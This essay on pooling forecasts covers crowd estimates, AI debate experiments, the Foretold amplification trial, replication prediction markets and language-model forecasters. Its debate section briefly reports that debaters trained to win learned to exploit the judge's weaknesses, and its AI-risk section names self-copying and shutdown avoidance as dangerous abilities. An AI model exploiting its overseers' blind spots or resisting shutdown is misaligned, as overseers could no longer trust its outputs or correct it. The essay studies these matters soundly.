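| Average of four groups' agreed answers | 25 + 100/4 = 50 |

Adding people to the crowd can't reduce its bias, but adding groups does reduce the variance between them. The groups therefore have to stay separate, or they might all make the same mistake.

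The experiments in Zurich and Buenos Aires don't contradict each other. In Zurich, people saw numbers without reasons, and the researchers examined each group of 12 separately. In Buenos Aires, people exchanged reasons, and the researchers combined groups that hadn't influenced each other. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four other experiments and found that the effect of influence also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. Neither result is therefore likely to hold for every kind of question.

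The Buenos Aires result also calls for caution. People discussed only four questions, and the evidence that their groups were less biased than the average of their first estimates was fairly weak (p = 0.03). The crowd's mean may also have been easy to beat. In Zurich, a few huge guesses raised the mean so much that it was closer to the truth than a student's own estimate only 21% of the time. The geometric mean, which averages logarithms, was closer 77% of the time by a logarithmic measure. In Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues removed the most extreme guesses, but a better averaging formula might still have narrowed the gap between the crowd and the discussion groups.

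To test whether groups were merely using a better formula, the researchers compared the groups' agreed answers with the results of seven rules for combining the members' first estimates, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. The agreed answers were more accurate than all seven. In a repeat of the experiment, 100 students rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest among descriptions of what they had done.

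Averaging people's private answers after the discussion was more accurate overall than averaging the answers their groups agreed on. It was more accurate still when each person came from a different group. The average of five such answers, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates. Teams in the Good Judgment Project's tournament similarly shared their reasons but forecast separately. An organiser can therefore use discussion to improve people's estimates and then average them.

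### Judges who hear two advocates

Members of a group usually want to find the right answer, but an organiser may also have to listen to people who want to win. AI safety researchers have studied this situation since 2018, when Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides which is right. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one advocate argues for an answer, true or false, and the judge asks questions.

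*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't fully access. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that debates between stronger language models could also help weaker judges who couldn't see the text, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text that year, judges didn't consistently do better than when they answered directly.

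*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate could help in the experiments with hidden texts by bringing out evidence from the passage. Averaging the answers of judges who hadn't seen the passage couldn't have supplied that evidence. So these experiments show that debate can transfer information, but not that it helps people weigh information they already have.

Newer studies test whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time. Language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

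Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. In one debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported exploratory research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose an answer before and after the debate. About half of them started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

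| Judges and method | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% | 0.028 |
| People, single advocate | 51% | 49% | 1.0 |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 51% | 58% | 1.0 |
| People, debate with a weighted vote of several judges | 46% | 65% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% | 0.068 |

These results suggest that debate can help people without a hidden text, but the benefit is modest. After a debate, single judges were right 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also started 10 points lower than the people who heard a single advocate, so part of their improvement may come from a starting score that was low by chance. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value was 1.0, so this experiment provides no real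 evidence for that.

The best result for people came from a weighted vote of several judges after the debate, which combined argument with pooling. Letting judges argue among themselves was riskier. In panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, but it used subjective questions, so the researchers couldn't measure whether judges became more accurate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters to win improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

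The questions in all these factual debates already have answers, and a capable debater may know them. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Elasky and colleagues, which found that without hidden information, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Two advocates arguing about how many passengers the tram line will have in five years may not have that advantage over the judge.

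### The case for base rates

A forecaster can nearly always find reasons why a particular event will or won't happen, but she can't check how much they matter until the outcome is known. She may therefore do better to ignore the details and use the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.

Suppose that one in ten new tram lines reaches its passenger target, and that planners can make a persuasive case for 60% of the lines that succeed and 30% of those that fail. Hearing a persuasive case for a line should double its odds of success from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

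| Forecast after hearing the persuasive case | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 18%, the correct response | 0.149 |
| 10%, ignoring the argument | 0.155 |
| 60%, believing the argument too readily | 0.324 |

In this example, the forecaster gains very little from listening to the argument even if she responds perfectly, but she can lose a lot by overreacting. A group discussion might not protect her, because people struggle to recognise the correct argument in problems about base rates. Navajas and colleagues mention a similar view from political theory, which recommends sharing and averaging numbers to make predictions, and exchanging reasons to solve problems.

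The Good Judgment Project's tournament gives this view some support, since always forecasting the base rate would have beaten the typical untrained forecaster. But superforecasters, who discussed each question in detail, did far better than the base rate. Reasoning about particular events can therefore improve on a crude base rate, at least for skilled people who get regular feedback. The tournament didn't compare the same people reasoning with and without base rates, so it can't show how much the reasoning and the base rates each contributed.

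### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 discussing whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a question with no obvious base rate. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts on the subject. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

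| Median probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even these small changes may not be due to the discussion, because many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused them to update. The two sides didn't simply misunderstand each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed on a good deal. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, that AI will have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years.

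The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would find that the systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The skeptics were generally more willing to change their minds in response to such demonstrations than to theoretical arguments.

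The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. But both groups also appealed to the past. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out. The base-rate objection can't settle which past cases are relevant.

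One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that predicting a break with the past requires complicated arguments. Another agreed, but said that a complicated argument probably isn't good enough if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. That is a reasonable point, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions that closed within months, and nobody knows how well their skill carries over to questions about the year 2100. We also can't tell from the disagreement which side is wrong.

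Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement. The simple average of the two final medians is about 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. An organiser would need an argument to choose between these averages.

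## Trials in which a crowd predicts a slower investigation

An organiser can score forecasts on questions that nobody can yet settle, such as the dispute about AI and the year 2100, by comparing them with a trusted evaluator's later verdict. In 2019, a team tried this on Foretold, an online prediction platform. They wanted to apply one good researcher's judgement to more questions than she had time to study.

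### How the Foretold trial worked

The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the second half of the organisers' write-up, describes the procedure. Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. For each claim, she rated its importance to the book and spent three minutes making a first guess about the claim.

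Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. They gave a distribution over the scale from 0% to 100% rather than a single probability. Someone who expected her to find a claim fairly accurate might put most of the weight between 60% and 80%. Forecasters could see the current average of everyone's predictions, and many wrote comments explaining their own.

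Van Nostrand used a random number generator to pick eight of the ten claims, spent six hours on them, and recorded her verdicts as distributions too. The forecasters received a fixed fee plus a bonus for predicting her verdicts better than the group's average did.

The nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments, whom the organisers had met mainly through other prediction platforms and effective altruism events. Some of the forecasters were about as skilled as superforecasters. After the trial, the organisers decided to repeat it with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay and had no particular interest in forecasting.

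### Why random checks let the method scale

The random choice gave forecasters a reason to be careful about every claim, as in Gooen's example of the paper reviewer. This remains true if the organiser adds more claims, as long as she also raises the payments.

Suppose a good forecast earns a $50 bonus if Van Nostrand checks the claim. When she checks eight claims out of ten, careful work on any one claim is worth $40 on average. If the organiser lists 100 claims and she still checks eight, careful work is worth $4 per claim. The organiser has to raise the bonus to $500 to restore the $40 average. Van Nostrand still works for six hours, but the total bonuses for a forecaster who does well on every claim rise from $400 to $4,000.

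Random checking saves only the evaluator's time. The organisers say that it moves the bottleneck from a few trusted researchers to prize money and competent forecasters. This can be worthwhile when the researcher is very busy and the forecasters have time to spare.

But the trial hardly tested this advantage, because Van Nostrand checked 80% of the claims. With a hundred claims and eight checks, most of a forecaster's pay would depend on which claims were randomly chosen for checking. Some people might then work less carefully or not take part.

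### The scores and the costs

The organisers took a simple average of the forecasters' final distributions and scored it against her verdicts with a version of the log score, where zero is perfect.

| Prediction of Van Nostrand's verdicts | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Average of the 19 forecasters | about −0.5 |
| Average of the crowdworkers | about −4 |
| Her own three-minute guesses | about −4 |

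The organisers compare a score of −4 to giving a 5% chance to an event that then happens. So the forecasters predicted her verdicts far better than she had herself, while the crowdworkers barely improved on her first guesses.

The crowdworkers weren't told that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so they couldn't look up how she had assessed other books. They also spent less effort and used simpler distributions. The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks from the averages, because there were so few claims that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the trial.

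The organisers also estimated whether the forecasts were worth their cost. They surveyed the participants about the value of their time and calculated that a forecast from the 19 people cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, excluding the organisers' own time. To measure the benefit, they treated the mean of her final distribution as the truth and compared how much the forecasters and her own research had each improved on her first guess. Dividing the relative benefit by the relative cost gave 72% or 73%; the write-up uses both figures.

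This implies that the forecasters provided about 88% of the benefit of Van Nostrand's research (0.73 × 120%) but cost a fifth more. Anyone who could hire her for longer would have done better to do so. The organisers reply that forecasts can be worth buying even at this price, because forecasters can work on many questions at once and the evaluator can't. They also hadn't tried to keep costs down. The crowdworkers' benefit was negative, because their average forecast gave her final answer less probability than her first guess had.

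A commenter pointed out that the benefit calculation uses only the mean of Van Nostrand's distribution, although the organisers had asked forecasters to predict the whole distribution, including how unsure she would be. A forecaster who put all their weight near that mean would score very well on this measure even if Van Nostrand remained very uncertain. This may explain why the crowdworkers did slightly better than Van Nostrand's first guesses on the log score but worse on the benefit measure.

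### What else could explain the result

Most of the forecasters' improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The organisers offer three possible reasons. On most claims, the first person to predict was one of the best forecasters in the trial. Later forecasters may have stayed close to the average shown on screen. Much of the benefit may also have come from making the predictions less certain, which takes only two or three different distributions.

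If the early forecasters were simply good, the trial is mainly evidence for finding good forecasters and only weakly supports pooling. The method might then also cost less. If the cost were spread evenly over the 19 people, two would cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand. But an organiser would need to know in advance which two to ask, and the trial doesn't show how to tell.

The explanation about uncertainty is less flattering, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing history. Suppose someone divides the scale into ten equal bands, puts 90% on one of them, and splits the other 10% evenly among the rest. If Van Nostrand's verdict falls in the favoured band half the time, the average log score in base 2 is −3.3, the same as for an even spread over all ten bands. Averaging this overconfident distribution with the even one puts 50% on the favoured band and about 5.6% on each of the others,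 which improves the average score to −2.6.

A three-minute guess could easily have been overconfident in this way. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* says in a footnote that averaging the predictions with a uniform distribution would have improved them. A good test would therefore compare the forecasters with a widened version of Van Nostrand's first guesses. If the widened guesses scored near −0.5, the forecasters would have contributed little knowledge. How the two groups expressed uncertainty might also explain some of the gap between them, since the crowdworkers didn't use the more flexible distributions that protect against large losses.

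Van Nostrand also read some of the forecasters' comments before she reached her verdicts. The organisers had removed predictions and opinions from the comments but left the sources and arguments. One forecaster had called the claim about Britain's legal climate more likely true than not, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the king's power and strengthened merchants. Van Nostrand saw the reasons but not the opinion. A reader can guess which conclusion those reasons support, and the filter couldn't add evidence the forecasters hadn't mentioned. After recording her verdicts, she saw the full comments and all the predictions and changed none of her verdicts, but she had already used the forecasters' evidence.

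Van Nostrand informally estimates that the comments saved her between zero and one hour per claim. The cost calculation doesn't include this time saved.

To check her reliability, she spent three more hours on each of two claims, and after a week she reread her notes on the others and gave new verdicts. The organisers found her highly consistent. This makes it less likely that the forecasters were predicting random variation in how she turned her beliefs into numbers, but she could have made the same mistakes both times.

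The forecasters might also have shared Van Nostrand's mistakes. One commenter noted that many of them came from her community, whose members may tend to disagree with conventional wisdom on certain topics. Shared opinions would help them predict her verdicts without bringing anyone closer to the truth. The commenter thought this probably explained only a small part of their success. An organiser replied that the team didn't claim to have got much closer to the truth, and hoped instead to speed up deliberation.

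The organisers had already run two similar trials with roughly a tenth of the forecasting effort, and the crowd predicted the evaluations poorly in both. They disclosed this and published the data. The better result in this trial may well reflect the extra effort, but it is also the best of three attempts and is based on eight claims from one book, judged by one evaluator. The organisers call the project an exploration rather than an experiment, and do not consider any single result very robust.

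### Is it more than ordinary delegation?

The commenter who asked why a busy researcher shouldn't just hire ten people gave further reasons to prefer hiring. An employer can pay more for a clear explanation, or for useful work on a topic she never investigates herself. She can also reward an employee for showing her that she is biased, whereas under the forecasting scheme, someone who spots the evaluator's bias earns the most by predicting that she will stay biased.

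The scheme also rewards only certain kinds of knowledge. An engineer who knows about a fault in the tram line's tunnels profits from that knowledge only if other forecasters have missed the fault and the transport economist will find it during her six weeks of study.

Gooen, one of the organisers, agreed that employing people could also count as amplification and said he wasn't sure what to call the method. He expected forecasting systems to have two advantages over hiring. Forecasters can see the current average, so they can learn from each other and compete, and a standard procedure produces accuracy records that an organiser can use to improve it. But he conceded that forecasting systems are less flexible and would probably be relatively expensive in the short term.

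These are hopes for later versions, and the 2019 trial had no comparison group of hired researchers. Another commenter suggested using the word "amplification" only for schemes that are clearly more efficient and whose costs don't grow disproportionately as they expand. A benefit-cost ratio of 73% does not meet that standard, although a busy evaluator might still find the scheme useful.

The organisers also warn that the questions a crowd can answer may not be the important ones. They imagine a crowd predicting which start-ups an investor will fund after studying them. The crowd predicts that she will fund none of them and is right in 99 cases out of 100, but she makes most of her money from the one exception. A high average score could hide this failure.

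### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Ought, a research group that studied amplification, tried something similar with algorithms. According to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a careful judgement can take five hours, so collecting enough to train a machine-learning system is extremely expensive. The group hoped to train a system mostly on quick judgements and have it predict the slow ones.

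*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports on about 25,000 probability judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In the first, people compared quantities without looking anything up, for example judging whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered within 15 seconds, and could revise their answer over the next minute and again over the following three minutes. In the second, people judged whether statements by American politicians were true. They could search the internet, and had 30 seconds, then another 90 seconds, then another six minutes.

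The algorithms had to predict each person's final answer, whether or not it was right. The table gives their mean squared errors, where lower is better. The best overall algorithm ignored who was answering and used everyone's judgements about the same question.

| Way of predicting people's slow judgements | Quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Algorithm trained on quick and slow judgements | 0.098 | 0.123 |
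| Same algorithm, with most slow judgements removed | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Assume everyone is certain of the right answer | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Know the right answer and people's usual confidence in it | 0.111 | 0.112 |

When the researchers removed the slow judgements from 97% of the training cases, the algorithm kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50% for questions about quantities, and about 70% for political statements. Evans and colleagues warn that their data are probably unsuitable for testing whether quick judgements can make up for missing slow ones. People learned little between their quick and slow answers, so the slow answers weren't much more accurate and the quick ones often predicted them well. The slow judgements also took only a few minutes, which is short for an investigation meant to be slow.

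The data had other problems. Many people answered only a handful of questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of them were equally skilled. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it difficult.

The row for assuming that everyone is certain of the right answer shows that someone who knew every answer and made this assumption would have predicted other people's judgements much less accurately than someone who always said 50%. A forecaster in a scheme like Foretold's therefore has to estimate what the evaluator will find out, as well as what is true.

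### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiments were closer to the original idea of amplification, because they split the work among people who each saw only a small piece of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether such people could reach the same verdict as someone who had read the whole text.

The texts were film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each with supporting quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the case. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the case. Some estimated how likely it was that the quotations supported a smaller claim. Others assumed the smaller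 claims were true and estimated how likely it was that they supported the main one.

At least four judges assessed each step. The researchers combined the judges' answers and accepted the main claim only if every step passed. This rule makes sense when accepting a false claim is the worse mistake, but an error at any step can lead to rejecting a true one.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
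|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Main claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps with smaller claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judging separate steps worked best, but only by a few points, and the researchers don't claim a real difference between it and the version with quotations alone. Some judges in the version with steps also saw more text, up to 600 characters instead of 400, though that is still short compared with a review of about 5,000 characters.

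These figures also overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. For the separate steps, they used nearly the lowest judgement on each and required it to exceed 23%. Using the median and requiring more than 75% would have lowered the accuracy to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the choice of rule largely determined the result.

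Many of the mistakes came from the way the experts had split the argument. In one case, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world. The expert split it into two smaller claims, that the film had a political message and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Both were reasonable, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the difference, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations. Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread over whole paragraphs, which no short quotation could convey.

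Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help. The experiment had neither, and it shows that people with very little context can catch some bad arguments, but not that splitting up an investigation leads to the same conclusion. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and chose claims that suited the method.

### A forecast that nobody could score

In the summer of 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus applied the same idea to AI. It asked what a researcher named Buck would predict, once he was better informed, about the computing power used in the largest machine-learning training run before 2030 (*Amplified forecasting*, 2020).

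The question about Buck's prediction was due to resolve on 26 July 2020, less than a month after it opened, whereas forecasts of the computing power itself could not be checked until 2030. Twenty-three people took part. Their median was 12.3 on the question's scale, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 9.0 and 16.4.

Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so nobody could score the forecasts. When a trial relies on an evaluator, the crowd's accuracy can't be measured unless the investigation produces a usable verdict. Van Nostrand's trial avoided this problem because she had agreed to a fixed procedure and number of hours.

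### Forecasting whether studies will replicate

The result of a replication doesn't depend on one person's opinion, so replications are a much better test of whether a crowd can anticipate slow research. In a replication, researchers repeat a published study with new data to see whether they get the same finding. This can take months, while a forecaster can read the original paper in an hour.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran prediction markets on 44 psychology studies that other teams were replicating. Results came in for 41 of the studies, and 16 of those replicated. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets predicted 71% of the results correctly. A survey of the same people before they traded predicted 58% correctly.

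The base rate makes these figures less impressive. Since 25 of the 41 studies failed to replicate, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 61% of the time, more often than the survey. Nobody knew this rate beforehand, and the traders were too optimistic: their average price implied about a 55% chance of replication, but only 39% of the studies replicated.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects in *Predicting replicability*. About half replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right about 50% of the time. The markets were right 73% of the time. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for the average survey answers, so most of the useful information was already in the simple average. Based on the squared correlations, either method could account for about a third of the variation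 in outcomes.

The largest test is SCORE, a programme that began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams forecast the replicability of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. One, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes the other team's procedure, in which small groups held a structured discussion of each claim and the team then combined the members' estimates mathematically. As in Foretold's scheme, the forecasters covered far more claims than anyone had the resources to check.

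The final results appeared in April 2026. Researchers had tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the main report on these attempts, found that 151 of the claims (55%) replicated, or 49% when counted by paper. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the discussion groups were right 76% of the time and the markets 78%.

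| Forecasts | Findings checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2015 | about 40 | 58% |
| Markets, 2015 | 41 | 71% |
| Markets, four projects pooled, 2021 | 103 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 76% |
| SCORE markets | 37 | 78% |

The SCORE percentages come from a small sample of 37 high-powered replications. Scores of 76% and 78% correspond to 28 and 29 correct answers, so the groups and the markets differed by one claim. With so few claims, the groups' long-run accuracy could plausibly be from about 60% to 87%. Both percentages are also probably a little too high, because each comes from the measure on which that method scored highest.

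Several projects using different studies and methods have found that a crowd can predict the results of replications clearly better than chance. Unlike Van Nostrand, the replicators collected new data and followed protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance, so the forecasters had little opportunity to influence the results. These projects are much stronger evidence than the Foretold trial that people can predict the result of a slow investigation. They don't show that people could do the same for historical claims or ten-year projections, where the investigator has to weigh sources instead of running a statistical test.

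It is unclear how much expertise matters. In 2020, Hoogeveen and colleagues gave laypeople short descriptions of 27 social-science studies, and their predictions were right 59% of the time, well below the markets' usual results. But in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) found that after a structured discussion, beginners and more experienced people both did somewhat better than chance, with no significant difference between them. The study had only 29 high-powered replications to compare against, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

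Automated forecasts have been less reliable. SCORE also tested three machine methods, and the Center for Open Science reports that none of them predicted replications consistently well. It then held a public competition for automated methods. Tyner, in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, compares the results with the Brier score of 0.25 for always saying 50%:

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, highest-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth |
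|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the lowest-rated fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The later systems could separate strong claims from weak ones, but in the last round many were overconfident about the claims they rated highest. The count also favors the teams because it uses each team's best set of predictions, which nobody could identify until the outcomes were known.

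Replications can be wrong too, which limits how well any forecaster can score. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original study had reported. But the typical effect they found was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 would miss a real correlation of 0.10 about 56% of the time.

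*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined the methods that SCORE used to decide whether a study had replicated. With typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite conclusion. If replications gave the wrong answer for 15% of claims, a forecaster who always knew the truth would appear to be right only 85% of the time. Some of the crowds' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the replications.

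## Language-model forecasters

An organiser can now assemble a crowd of forecasters without recruiting people, by running one language model on the same question ten times or by asking ten different models. The answers vary because a model chooses its words partly at random and, if it can search the web, may find different articles each time. The organiser can also have a model research a set of subquestions, so both pooling forecasts and splitting questions are now much easier to test on real events.

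### Catching up with human experts

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, pooled the forecasts of 12 models and compared the result with the pooled forecasts of about 900 people in a forecasting tournament. The models couldn't search for news, and some were no more accurate on their own than a constant forecast of 50%, but the pool was about as accurate as the human crowd. The comparison used only about 30 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, gave models a news search. Their system was nearly as accurate as the human crowd in that study, which had a Brier score of 0.149.

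*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 newer models on 464 Metaculus questions and pooled five runs of each. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135, but people with strong records on Metaculus did significantly better.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares models with superforecasters on a public leaderboard called ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put superforecasters ahead of every model. By July 2026, the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Comparing the top system, from the company Cassi AI, with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but also with a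 small gap.

This comparison has weaknesses. The human forecasts date from 2024 and the models now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. *The copier line*, which examines the scoring code, points out that the superforecasters' 57 questions from prediction platforms count as much as their 521 questions about data such as share prices. Each platform question therefore has about nine times the weight of a data question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's objection that with new tests every two weeks, some system will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

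Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its bots and its human experts (Pros) answer the same questions. Its early 2026 tournament compared the pooled forecasts of a team of top bots with those of ten Pros on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25 against the Pros, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the Pros were more accurate. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

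Individual Pros had a clearer lead, with nine of the ten ranking above every bot. The ranking summed points, which penalised bots that skipped questions, but a pool of bots still seems closer to expert level than any single bot.

### How alike the models' errors are

Pooling can't remove errors that all the models share. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions that had already closed. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for correlated errors, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging their forecasts would lower the Brier score from a typical model's 0.175 to roughly 0.15. The Metaculus community scored 0.084, though its members, unlike the models, could follow the news.

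But the correlation of 0.77 overstates how similarly the models judge questions. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and half the events happen, their forecasts are uncorrelated but their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

Spiro's figure therefore shows how little averaging can improve the Brier score, but it is weak evidence that the models have the same misconceptions. Spiro contrasts this figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, which is a fair comparison only if the earlier researchers measured errors in the same way. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

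Questions with a fixed numerical answer avoid most of this difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, similar to those in the almanac experiments. The models' average errors on the same items had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 in analyses that limited the influence of extreme items. With a correlation of 0.65, the average of 15 models has 67% of a single model's error variance. Errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than across them, so an organiser can't assume that using models from several companies will make the errors independent.

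She may do better to look for models whose forecasts differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that their company, Mantic, had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it from the team lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other models made very similar forecasts.

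These gains are small. An extra 1.7 points is like assigning the right answer a probability of 70.8% instead of 70%. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which makes the winner look better than it would on new questions. They give no confidence intervals, and treat the order of the models' contributions as more reliable than their sizes.

### How many forecasts are enough

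The formula for correlated errors also shows how quickly the benefit of extra runs shrinks. If all the runs have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, n runs provide 1 − 1/n of the improvement that an unlimited number would give. Two runs provide half of it, five provide 80%, and ten provide 90%. The correlation affects the size of the total improvement but not these shares.

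*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found much the same pattern with a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model search the news independently, and each makes a forecast. Accuracy improved sharply from one copy to five, but only modestly from five to 15. The table shows how different versions of the system scored on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
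|---|---|
| One run, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Average, without searching | 0.1230 |
| Average, then extremized | 0.1076 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging ten runs improved the score by about 4%. By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs would have brought the score to about 0.1135. In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, averaging the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone improved a typical individual's score by about a quarter. Forecasts from copies of one model differ much less than forecasts from different people. The difference between the first two rows implies that a run's forecast was typically only 6 or 7 percentage points from the average of its group.

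The median did no better than the mean here, presumably because few runs gave answers far from the rest. Among members of the public who forecast the same questions, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159.

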